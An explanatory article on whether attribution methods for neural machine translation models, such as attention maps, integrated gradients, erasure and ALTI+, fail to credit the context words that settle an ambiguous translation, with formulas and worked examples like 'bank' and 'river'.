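# Do attribution methods overlook surrounding context when a translation is difficult?

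## How does a translation model use context, and what do attribution methods measure?

An attribution method, also called a saliency method, scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. Machine translation researchers use these methods to study which words of a source sentence led a model to a given word of the translation. For most words the answer is obvious, as when English "river" leads to German "Fluss". The methods become interesting, and perhaps unreliable, when a word has several possible translations and the choice depends on the surrounding words.

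In the sentence "He sat on the bank of the river", "bank" means the edge of a river, which is "Ufer" in German. The German word "Bank" means a financial institution or a bench. A model that chose "Bank" could write "Er saß auf der Bank", which is good German for a man sitting on a bench, so the mistranslation would not be obvious from the German alone. A correct translation is "Er saß am Ufer des Flusses". Here "bank" is the aligned word, the source word that "Ufer" translates, and "river" is the cue, the word that shows which translation is right. An attribution method that overlooked context would give "bank" nearly all the credit for "Ufer" and "river" almost none. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how much the model used "river" to choose "Ufer".

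### From "bank" to "Ufer"

The translation models discussed here are Transformers, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A Transformer first splits the sentence into tokens, usually whole words for common words and pieces of words for rare ones. The 2017 English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, shared between the two languages. The network then converts each token into a vector called its embedding (512 numbers in that model) and adds a code for the token's position. At this stage, "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

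The encoder, the first half of the network, changes that. It is a stack of layers, six in the original, and each layer has a self-attention step followed by a small feed-forward network that works on every position separately. In self-attention each position computes three vectors from the one it holds: a query, a key and a value. The network takes the dot product of the query at "bank" with the key at every position in the sentence, and a softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The output at "bank" is the sum of all the values under those weights. For all positions at once:

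$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing too large. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel (eight "heads" in the original) and adds the result to its input vector through a residual connection. In *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the design, Uszkoreit (2017) explained self-attention with almost the same example, "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The word "river" can receive a high weight when the network recomputes the vector for "bank", and he reported seeing this in an English–French model.

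In this process, called context mixing, the vector at one position takes in information from other positions. Estimates of how much mixing occurs depend on how it is measured. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, found that in the last encoder layer of a six-layer German–English model, 41% of the contribution to a position's vector came from the token at that position. In a twelve-layer multilingual model, the figure was above 47%. Other tokens supplied the rest. They cite an earlier gradient-based estimate, for an encoder-only language model, that put the token's own share at around 10%.

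Within a single layer the mixing is gentler. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, compared the size of what the other tokens add at a position with the size of what the position keeps of itself:

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert+\lVert \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

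In models trained to fill in a hidden word, this ratio was considerably below one half. But a little mixing in each layer can add up to a lot over six or twelve layers. None of these figures is specific to difficult words, but they make it likely that the encoder's final vector at "bank" contains some information from "river".

The decoder, the second half, writes the translation one token at a time. It computes the probability of a translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ as a product over the steps:

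$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the target prefix, the tokens written so far. A decoder layer has three parts. Masked self-attention mixes the positions of the prefix and blocks any view of later ones. Cross-attention then takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output, so that each step of the translation can draw on every source position. A feed-forward network follows. *Attention Is All You Need* set out this arrangement in 2017, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives it as the standard one.

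The word "river" can affect "Ufer" in several ways. The encoder may mix information about "river" into the vector at "bank", and cross-attention then picks it up from there. Cross-attention may also draw on the position of "river" directly. Less obviously, "river" can affect "Ufer" through the German words already written. The word before "Ufer" is "am", a contraction of "an dem", which fits the neuter "Ufer" but cannot precede the feminine "Bank". Once the decoder has written "am", grammar almost rules out "Bank". In that case, "river" had its effect one token earlier, and an attribution computed for "Ufer" alone may correctly fall on the prefix.

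Decoder-only large language models translate without a separate encoder. A single stack of masked self-attention layers processes the instruction, the English sentence and the German written so far as one sequence, so there is no cross-attention to inspect. Because of the mask, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, "river" comes after "bank", so the vector at "bank" can contain no information about "river". The model can combine the two words only at "river" or at a later position, including those from which it predicts the German tokens. A finding about where an encoder–decoder model represents context therefore needs to be tested again before it is applied to a decoder-only model. Most work on attribution in translation still uses the older encoder–decoder design. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh,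 Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes its attribution maps from Marian-MT and mBART, encoder–decoder models with about 74 million and 610 million parameters.

### Attribution maps

A translation model makes a decision at every step, whereas a classifier makes only one, so an attribution method produces a table of scores for it instead of a single list. In this table, called the attribution map, the entry $A_{ij}$ is the importance of input token $i$ for output token $j$. The source tokens usually label the rows and the target tokens the columns. A second block can hold the scores of the target prefix, which grows by one token at each step.

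Most researchers don't need to program attribution methods themselves. *Inseq*, a software library published by Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), applies a range of these methods to encoder–decoder and decoder-only models. It merges the scores of word pieces into scores for words and lets the user include or leave out the target prefix. It can also force the model through a translation it would not have produced, so researchers can compute attributions for "Bank" as well as "Ufer". For contrastive attribution, it can explain the difference between two outputs.

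Their paper includes an attribution map for a multilingual model that translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", with "zijn" (his) where "haar" (her) belongs. In the column for "zijn", the source word "her" scores 0.21 and "teacher" 0.03, while "leraar" (male teacher), in the prefix, scores 0.13. Sarti and colleagues drew attention to the low score of "teacher" and the higher one of "leraar". It is just as odd that "her" has the highest score in the column, since the model mistranslated that word. The scores in the map are all positive, and they measure how strongly a token affects the output, not whether it pushed the model towards that output or away from it.

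### The methods and their formulas

The model gives the target token a score $F$, for instance the probability of "Ufer" given the source and the prefix. Source token $j$ has embedding $e_j$, with components $e_{jk}$.

Gradient saliency rests on the derivative of $F$ with respect to the embedding:

$$a_j=\left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_j}\right\rVert_2$$

It measures how fast the score for "Ufer" would change if one nudged the embedding of token $j$. Input × gradient multiplies each component of the derivative by the matching component of the embedding:

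$$a_{jk}=e_{jk}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{jk}}$$

so that a dimension counts only if the model is sensitive to it and the token has some of it.

Both methods start with one number per embedding dimension for each token, and these numbers must be combined into a single score. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gives the length of the vector and is never negative, while a plain sum keeps the sign. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, and "bank" has the components 3 and −3 while "river" has 2 and 2. The norm ranks "bank" higher, 4.2 to 2.8, but the sum ranks "river" higher, 4 to 0. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the norm after finding that averaging the components worked less well for helping a second model learn to translate.

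Plain gradients have a known defect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated it with the function $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the input plainly made the difference between 0 and 1. A translation model that gives "Ufer" a probability close to 1 may be on just such a plateau. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $e'$ that stands for the absence of information (a zero embedding, for text) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

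$$a_{jk}=(e_{jk}-e'_{jk})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_{jk}}\,d\alpha$$

This credits a token with its contribution to the whole change in output between the baseline and the input. In the toy case it gives the correct score of 1. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. The method has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Summing the entries of each token's vector preserves this property, but taking the vector's L2 norm does not.

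Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the words. This matters for "bank" and "river" because the translation "Ufer" depends on both. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and the inputs 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$. Another method, from economics, averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on and assigns half to each. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. When two words act jointly, a low score for one of them may therefore reflect the method's rule for dividing credit as much as the model's behavior.

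Averaged attention involves no derivatives. It takes the cross-attention weights that the network computes anyway and averages them over the $L$ decoder layers and $H$ heads:

$$a_{t,j}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$$

The result is the average weight that decoding step $t$ gave to the encoder's vector at position $j$. That vector can include information from words at other positions, so a weight on "bank" may also be a weight on much of the information from "river".

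Erasure is the most direct of the methods. One removes token $j$, or masks it, and sees how much less probable the output becomes:

$$a_j=\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\setminus j})$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a relative version of this difference on tagging and sentiment models. Some scores were negative, meaning that the model did better without the word. This happened with "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where a word that is usually an insult is part of the praise. The drawback of erasure is that it can leave an incomplete sentence, such as "He sat on the bank of the", and a model may do badly on it only because its training data contained little like it.

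Value Zeroing avoids mutilating the input. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, set only the value vector of token $j$ to zero and left all queries and keys alone, so that the attention weights stay as they were. They then compared the new vector at position $i$ with the old one:

$$C_{i,j}=1-\cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The Value Zeroing score measures how much the representation at $i$ changes direction when $j$ contributes nothing to it. The method was tested on BERT, an encoder-only model that fills in hidden words, using sentences in which one cue determines the correct word. In "Jeffrey has not passed [these] museums", for example, the plural "museums" calls for "these" rather than "this". BERT was right 96% of the time, so it must have used the cues. Value Zeroing gave the cues more weight than the other context-mixing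 measures did, while raw attention weights were worse than random numbers at identifying them. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later applied the method to sentences with several cues and scaled the scores to sum to 1, so that each can be read as a share of the total.

That result is about language models, not translation, where Value Zeroing has a separate problem. If the method zeroes the value computed from the encoder's output at "bank", it also removes whatever the encoder mixed into that output from "river", and so attributes both words' contributions to "bank".

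ALTI addresses this directly, by tracing contributions back through the layers. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, started from the fact that the output $o_i$ of an attention block is, bias terms aside, a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each input position. The closer one of these vectors lies to the sum, the more it contributed:

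$$c_{i,j}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert o_i\rVert_1-\lVert o_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert o_i\rVert_1-\lVert o_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\right)}$$

The distances are Manhattan distances, sums of absolute differences, because a few outsized dimensions would otherwise dominate. Each layer $l$ yields a matrix $C^l$ of such contributions, and multiplying the matrices follows every path from the input tokens to the top of the stack:

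$$R=C^{L}\cdot C^{L-1}\cdots C^{1}$$

An older technique, attention rollout, multiplies attention weights in the same way but assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of each layer's output. ALTI+ extends ALTI to translation models. It multiplies the cross-attention contributions by those of the whole encoder and also measures the contributions of the target prefix.

To illustrate the multiplication with invented numbers, suppose 0.7 of cross-attention's contribution to "Ufer" comes from the position of "bank" and 0.1 from the position of "river". Suppose also that the vector at "bank" contains 0.5 "bank" and 0.3 "river", and the vector at "river" contains 0.6 "river" and 0.1 "bank". Tracing the contributions back to the input words gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.27 for "river" and 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.36 for "bank". A map that stopped at cross-attention would show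 0.1 for "river" and 0.7 for "bank", so the same model would appear to make little use of "river".

ALTI+ stops before the final softmax, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not explain each possible output word separately. It can show that "river" contributed to the vector from which the decoder predicted "Ufer", but not that "river" favoured "Ufer" over "Bank".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

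An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if it matches what people would point to. The usual tests of faithfulness are themselves forms of erasure. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the output falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how close it stays to its original value when only those tokens are kept. To test plausibility in translation, researchers have mostly compared maps with manual word alignments.

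An attribution map can easily meet one of these standards and fail the other. Imagine a model that translates "bank" as "Ufer" whenever somebody sits on one, whether or not the sentence mentions a river, because its training data contained few examples of people sitting on the financial kind. A faithful map of that model would give "river" a score near zero. A reader would take this for a failure of the method, although the score correctly reflects how little the model used the word. A high score on "river" would look right to the reader but be false. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the map, such as whether the model still writes "Ufer" when "river" is replaced with another word. Sundararajan and colleagues found it so hard to separate a model's errors from an attribution method's errors by experiment that they turned to axioms instead.

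How much this matters in practice depends on the sentence. When a model translates "river" as "Fluss", an attribution map that puts everything on the aligned word is probably both faithful and plausible. Problems arise when the aligned word is not enough to determine the translation, and researchers have studied several kinds of sentences where this happens. If a sentence contains an ambiguous noun such as "bank", the cue to its meaning is usually a few words away. An idiom such as "kick the bucket" may become "ins Gras beißen" (to bite into the grass) in German. No source word then aligns with "Gras", and each source word depends on the others for its meaning. To translate "teacher" into German, the model must choose between the masculine "Lehrer" and the feminine "Lehrerin", and the choice may depend on a "her" later in the sentence.

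The cue for translating a pronoun can be in another sentence. If "He sat on the bank of the river" is followed by "It was muddy", German uses "es" if "it" means the bank ("das Ufer") and "er" if it means the river ("der Fluss"). A model that translates one sentence at a time doesn't receive the noun along with the pronoun, so no attribution method could find the noun in the model's input.

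## What would count as overlooking the context?

The complaint about "bank" and "river" is that an attribution map may assign nearly all the attribution to the aligned word and little to the words around it. This is too vague to test, because "around" can mean nearby in the sentence, grammatically connected, or relevant in meaning, and these are often different words.

### Which words surround a word

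In the sentence "As the river widens, the bank on our left disappears", the words next to "bank" are "the" and "on". Its syntactic neighbours are its head and its dependents in a dependency parse, a tree in which every word except one is attached to another word, called its head. "Bank" is the subject of "disappears", which is therefore its head, and its dependents are "the" and "left". (Some grammars attach "on" to "bank" and "left" to "on", so the dependents vary with the scheme.) The semantic cue for translating "bank" as "Ufer" is "river" and perhaps, to a lesser extent, "widens". "River" is three words before "bank" in the sentence and three links away in the tree, through "widens" and "disappears".

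A map that gave half of its attribution to "the" and "on" would therefore give plenty of weight to the adjacent words and still leave out the word that mattered. A map with a high score on "river" would seem to overlook the context if someone checked only one word on either side. In other sentences, such as "He sat on the bank of the river", a check of the syntactic neighbours would also cover the cue, because "river" depends directly on "bank". If the noun that a pronoun refers to is in an earlier sentence, neither the adjacent words nor a parse will include it, since a parse covers one sentence at a time.

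These definitions all have their uses. For example, Nourbakhsh and colleagues mention an earlier translation system that biased the encoder's attention using each token's distance from its head. But if the worry is that a map leaves out whatever settled the translation, the semantic cue is the word to look for. In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) called such words "supporting context", the words needed to resolve the ambiguity. For a pronoun, these are its antecedents, the earlier mentions of the thing it refers to.

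Whether a method appears to overlook context can depend on whether "attribution to context" means attribution to the preceding sentences as a whole or only to a pronoun's antecedents. In one model that translates a sentence together with up to five preceding ones, the preceding sentences received 78% of the attribution for an ambiguous German pronoun, while the antecedents received less than 3%.

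### Context share and its chance level

Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, a later paper on large language models, divided the scores on a chosen set of tokens by the total and called the result the attribution percentage. Written as a fraction, it is

$$\text{share}(S)=\frac{\sum_{j\in S}a_j}{\sum_{j\in X}a_j}$$

Here $X$ is the whole input, $S$ is the chosen set and $a_j$ is the score of token $j$. When $S$ is the cue or another stated set of context tokens, the ratio is the context share. If "bank" scores 0.60, "river" scores 0.20 and the other eight words score 0.20 in total, the context share of "river" is 0.20. The ratio was used earlier in image recognition, where *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) introduced it as "relevance mass accuracy", with $S$ being the pixels of a region known to matter.

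The formula works only if no score is negative, but some attribution methods produce negative scores. Suppose an input of three words has the scores 0.6 for "bank", 0.3 for "river" and −0.5 for the remaining word. The total is 0.4, so "river" has a share of 0.75 and "bank" an impossible 1.5. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses absolute values in a test on images where only the location of the attribution mattered. Doing the same here gives "river" a share of 0.21, but it also credits a word for making "Ufer" less likely. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who needed non-negative maps for a different purpose, rescaled each column so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest 1. This would give "river" a share of 0.42. A published context share is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also explains how it handled negative scores.

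Even with the signs settled, a share is hard to read by itself. A share of 0.10 on "river" sounds like modest recognition of the cue. But the example sentence has ten words, and a map that gave them all the same score would also put 0.10 on "river". In a sentence of forty words, 0.10 would be four times what equal scores produce. The simplest chance level is therefore the set's fraction of the input, and dividing by it gives a number that one can compare across sentences:

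$$\text{ratio to chance}=\frac{\text{share}(S)}{|S|\,/\,|X|}$$

A value of 1 means that the map treats the cue like any other word.

Mohammed and Niculae give no chance level for the antecedents' share of less than 3%, but their data allow a rough estimate. Their German test data contain 599,197 tokens in 70,718 sentences, or about 8.5 tokens per sentence. At that length, six source sentences and their translations would come to roughly 100 tokens, and one antecedent on each side would make up 2% of them. This crude count suggests that the antecedents received about as much as equal scores would have given them, or slightly more. That is a weak result, but it isn't evidence that the method scored antecedents lower than other tokens.

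*Predicting Human Translation Difficulty with Neural Machine Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of correction to attention weights, dividing each measurement by its value under uniform attention. Its statistical models also controlled for a segment's length, frequency and position in the sentence. For measures based on rankings, *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for time-series models, offers a similar adjustment for how much of the input the true region covers.

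A test for overlooked context needs to control for position because some methods favour certain places in the sentence regardless of the words' meaning. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that in mBART, averaged attention gave most of its weight to the last input token for every target token. A cue in that position would get a large share whether or not it affected the translation. An easy check is to compare the shares along a source word's row. If "river" has a share of 0.20 in the column for "Ufer" and in every other German word's column, the 0.20 has nothing to do with the choice of "Ufer".

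Equal scores can also be too demanding a standard. The aligned word should normally get a large score, which leaves less for the other words. Suppose the aligned word "bank" has 0.90, the cue "river" has 0.05, and the other eight words share 0.05. "River" has only half of its chance level of 0.10. But it has half of the attribution that did not go to "bank", whereas an equal split among the nine remaining words would give it a ninth. The map clearly singles out the cue, and a reader who saw only the overall share would conclude the opposite. Using ranks doesn't automatically solve the problem. If the true region has k positions, the rank measure in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* counts how many of the k top-scoring positions fall inside it. With a single cue, only the top position counts, so "river" would score zero in second place. It seems best to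 report both the cue's overall share and its share after excluding the aligned word.

### Concentration

It is tempting to skip the choice of cue and simply measure how concentrated the map is. The usual measure is entropy. If the scores in a column are non-negative and add up to 1, so that $p_t$ is the share of token $t$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has the entire attribution and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$ for $n$ tokens, when all tokens have equal shares. For three tokens with shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.57 bits against a maximum of 1.58, so the map is concentrated. But the entropy is the same whether the 0.90 falls on the aligned word, the cue or a full stop, because the formula uses only the sizes of the shares, not which tokens they belong to.

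Entropy can also mislead in practice. Averaged attention in mBART has low entropy, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues traced this to the weight on the last input token, so it would be wrong to read it as fixation on the aligned word. High entropy isn't good evidence of attention to context either, since a map with equal scores everywhere has the highest possible entropy but doesn't single out "river".

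Lim and colleagues found something similar for words that are hard for people. They compared the reading and typing times of 312 human translators, working in 13 language pairs, with the attention weights of a translation model. In the encoder, source words that took people longer to read directed less attention to the words around them, and their attention had lower entropy. Lim and colleagues attributed the lower entropy to extra weight on the end-of-sentence marker, so what looks very much like neglected context may have another explanation. In cross-attention, by contrast, attention was spread more widely over the source for harder translations. Both results concern raw attention averaged over all heads and layers, so they do not show how another attribution method would treat the same words.

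### What the model used and what the map shows

Since a low context share on "river" is a mistake only if the model used the word, there are four possibilities:

| | The map shows the cue | The map does not show the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relies on the cue** | Correct | Failure to report context |
| **The model does not rely on the cue** | Context reported that the model did not use | Correct |

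The imagined model that writes "Ufer" whenever somebody sits on a bank belongs in the bottom row, where a map with nothing on "river" is correct. If replacing "river" with "road" makes the probability of "Ufer" collapse, the model belongs in the top row, and the same map has failed to report the cue. The opposite error, a high score on a cue that the model did not use, is arguably the more dangerous one, because it gives the model credit for an understanding that it lacks. (Replacing one word is only the simplest way to establish reliance, and it has complications of its own.)

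A context share shows which column of this table an example belongs in, but not which row. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which studies medical images, treats the overlap between a map and an expert's outline as a measure of plausibility. Overlap with a cue that a linguist has marked also measures plausibility. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of artificial image tests, acknowledges that a model may use only some of the features its designers planted, and that an explanation showing only those is equally correct. If a model uses "river" but not "widens", a map without "widens" is accurate, even though an annotator might reasonably have marked both words.

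An average can hide whether a method detects the model's reliance on the cue. Suppose the model relies on the cue in fifty of a hundred sentences and ignores it in the rest. A good method might give the cue a share of 0.30 in the first fifty and 0.02 in the others, for an average of 0.16. A useless method that always gave it 0.16 would have the same average. The two methods can be told apart only by grouping the sentences by reliance and averaging each group separately.

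Reliance and visibility are also matters of degree. The probability of "Ufer" may fall a little or a lot, and the context's share of the attribution may be only slightly above chance. Counting failures therefore requires a threshold for each, preferably set before anyone looks at the maps.

### Difficult compared with what?

Showing that methods overlook context when a translation is difficult requires comparing difficult sentences with easy ones. Bad maps for difficult sentences are not enough, since the maps for easy sentences may be just as bad. The easy sentences must resemble the difficult ones in everything else that affects the scores. For "As the river widens, the bank on our left disappears", a reasonable match is the same sentence with "tree" in place of "bank". The length, the grammar and the position of "river" stay the same, but "tree" becomes "Baum" with or without a river.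 If the model uses "river" to translate "bank", a method that tracks context should give "river" a higher share in the column for "Ufer" than in the column for "Baum".

Researchers mean several things by "difficult", and each meaning would lead them to select different sentences. A word may be ambiguous, so the translator must choose between words in the target language. The model may give the correct translation a low probability, measured as surprisal, $-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$. The model may translate the sentence badly. Or people may find the sentence hard to translate and take longer over it.

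Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, defined a text's difficulty by the quality of its translation. If human raters give the translation of one text 60 points out of 100 and that of another 90, the first text was harder for that model and that target language. They then ranked the texts of a 2024 translation competition by difficulty for one human translator and for four systems. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the human's ranking agreed with those of the systems at only 0.11 to 0.14, and the systems agreed with one another at only 0.15 to 0.22. So a text that is difficult for one model may well be easy for another.

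Surprisal and human effort agree better, though not on every kind of word. Of the measures Lim and colleagues tried, surprisal best predicted how long people took to produce a translation. But conjunctions such as "and" and "but" were among the easiest words for people, along with punctuation, yet they were hard for the translation model. Surprisal can also make a word look difficult when the model has two good options. If "Ufer" and "Flussufer" would both do, the model may divide its probability between them, which raises the surprisal of "Ufer".

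Selecting difficult examples by their errors would bias the comparison. A model that writes "Bank" for the edge of a river quite possibly did not use the word "river", and in that case a faithful map will show little attribution to it. A sample of mistranslations is thus likely to contain many context shares that are low but correct, and these would make every method seem to overlook context.

Length can distort the result in the other direction. All the automatic estimators of difficulty that Proietti and colleagues examined tended to rate longer texts as harder, and a single cue has a lower chance level in a longer text. One of the easiest texts in their data was the single word "Washington". A map of that input must put all its attribution on the aligned word, apart from any special tokens. An experiment that used such texts as its easy examples would seem to show that methods neglect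 context most when translation is easy, but only because those texts have no context to neglect.

Ambiguity is the most useful of these meanings here because it identifies in advance a choice the model has to make and, usually, the word that should settle it. Surprising or badly translated words don't come with this information. But an ambiguous word may not be difficult in the other senses. A good model may translate "bank" in "bank of the river" correctly almost every time because it uses "river".

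The quantity to compare is then the miss rate, the proportion of failures among the examples in which the model relied on the cue:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{relied on but not shown}}{\text{relied on}}$$

Suppose a model relies on a context cue in 60 of 100 difficult sentences and 20 of 100 easy ones, and an attribution method misses the cue in 30 of those 60 and 10 of those 20. The method fails three times as often in the difficult set, but its miss rate is 50% in both sets. It often overlooks context that the model uses, but it is no more likely to do so when the sentence is difficult.

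## Why can a method miss context that the model used?

An attribution map can leave out "river" even though the model depended on that word to choose "Ufer". This can happen in at least five ways, which affect different methods. One arises mainly when a word is ambiguous, but others can do at least as much harm in an easy sentence as in a hard one.

### Context mixing

Because the encoder has already mixed the source words, cross-attention weights can greatly understate a cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cross-attention puts 0.9 on the position of "bank" and 0.1 on the position of "river" when the model writes "Ufer". Suppose also that the encoder's vector at "bank" is 0.6 "bank" and 0.4 "river", and that its vector at "river" is 0.1 "bank" and 0.9 "river". Traced back to the input words, the shares are

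$$\text{bank: } 0.9\times 0.6+0.1\times 0.1=0.55\qquad \text{river: } 0.9\times 0.4+0.1\times 0.9=0.45$$

An attention map would give the cue 10%, but its traced share is 45%, most of which passed through the position of "bank". Ferrando and colleagues measured stronger mixing in two translation models than in this example. Researchers have observed high attention on ambiguous nouns, but it is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the surrounding words.

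The problem affects any method that stops at the encoder's output. Gradients with respect to the source embeddings avoid it because they pass back through the encoder. Erasure also avoids it, because removing "river" from the source changes the vector at "bank" too.

Tracing contributions back through the layers, as ALTI+ does, fixes this problem for attention maps. ALTI+ builds on attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, along with a variant called attention flow. Rollout multiplies the attention weights along a path, while attention flow treats them as pipe capacities, so a path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, "river" could receive 0.4 through the position of "bank" and 0.1 through its own, and "bank" could receive 0.6 and 0.1 through the same two positions. After rescaling, the cue's share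 would be 42%, compared with 45% with rollout.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word symbol and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared this ranking of tokens with each method's ranking in the top layer. The average correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The gain was much smaller in a sentiment classifier, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, respectively. These results show that tracing can help a lot, but neither model translates, so they don't show that it will help in translation.

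Tracing assumes that contributions multiply along a path and add up across paths. This treats an attention head as drawing on everything mixed into a vector in proportion, but a head can read only part of the vector. If one part of the vector at "bank" encodes the word itself and another part encodes the meaning that "river" supplied, a head that reads only the second part gets all its information from "river", yet tracing would credit "river" with 40% of it. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks between the attention steps, whose transformations are nonlinear. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the network's vectors change.

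Rollout can also exaggerate the context, because it fixes the residual connection's share at one half in every layer. After six layers, only $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%, of the vector at "bank" would have come through the residual connections alone. The measurements in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* contradict this assumption. If each layer kept, say, 80%, the figure would be 26%. For decoder-only models, Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods will favour the first tokens unless one corrects for this, because later positions can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse.

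Even before any mixing, an attention weight leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. Ferrando and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, report that the value vectors of a source sentence's final punctuation and end-of-sentence marker have lengths close to zero, so the decoder can put a large weight on them and take almost nothing from the source. In their own models, the weight on the end-of-sentence marker rose and fell with the contribution of the target prefix (the German words already written), which suggests that the model uses the marker to skip the source when those words are enough. In an invented example, the weights are 0.50 on the marker, 0.45 on "bank" and 0.05 on "river". If the marker contributes nothing and the other two vectors have equal lengths, "river" supplies 10% of what the decoder takes from the source, twice what its weight indicates.

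### The output that the map explains

Even a correctly traced map can hide the cue, simply because it answers a broader question than the reader has in mind. Before the final softmax, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "bank" and "river" make these contributions:

| | Added to the score of "Ufer" | Added to the score of "Bank" | Difference |
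|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| "river" | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

A map of the score of "Ufer" attributes 4 of its 5.5 points, or 73%, to "bank". This correctly explains why the score is high, but "bank" raises the score of the wrong translation by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which translation the model prefers. Contrastive attribution explains the difference between the two scores, and it attributes all of that difference to "river". If these were the only two possible translations, the model would give "Ufer" a probability of 88% with "river" in the sentence and 50% without it.

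Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended three methods in this way. For input × gradient, the contrastive score is

$$a_j^{*}=e_j\cdot\frac{\partial\,(s_{\text{Ufer}}-s_{\text{Bank}})}{\partial e_j}$$

where $s$ is the model's output for a word. The contrastive gradient norm takes the length of the same derivative, so it loses the sign. Contrastive erasure measures how much removing a token lowers the output for "Ufer" relative to the output for "Bank".

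They tested whether contrast helps a method find known evidence, using pairs of English sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where the evidence is "Katherine". A method scores 1 if it ranks the evidence first, 0.5 if it ranks it second, and so on. For GPT-2, contrast raised the average score on sentences of this kind from 0.47 to 0.79 for input × gradient, and from 0.76 to 0.96 for erasure. Because the sentences are so short, random scores averaged 0.72, which means input × gradient without contrast did worse than chance.

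When the evidence is right next to the predicted word, contrast can make attribution worse. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the word "this" rules out "mice". On such sentences, contrast lowered the score of input × gradient from 0.98 to 0.51 for GPT-2. It also lowered the score of erasure from 0.63 to 0.35, but raised it from 0.55 to 0.76 for GPT-Neo, a similar model. Yin and Neubig note that plain methods tend to give their highest score to the last word before the prediction, which works well when that word is the evidence. They found that contrast usually helps more when the evidence is further away. That is encouraging for cues such as "river", but these tests covered English grammar, not word meaning or translation.

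For translation, Yin and Neubig give five examples from an English–French model but no measurements. In one, the model translates "I like my old notebook better than my new notebook" and must choose between "carnet" (a paper notebook) and "ordinateur" (a computer) for the second "notebook". The most salient words in the plain map are "notebook" and the French word just before the prediction, but the earlier "carnet" also stands out in the contrastive map. A map of the source alone would have missed this cue, because it is in the target prefix (the French text before the prediction).

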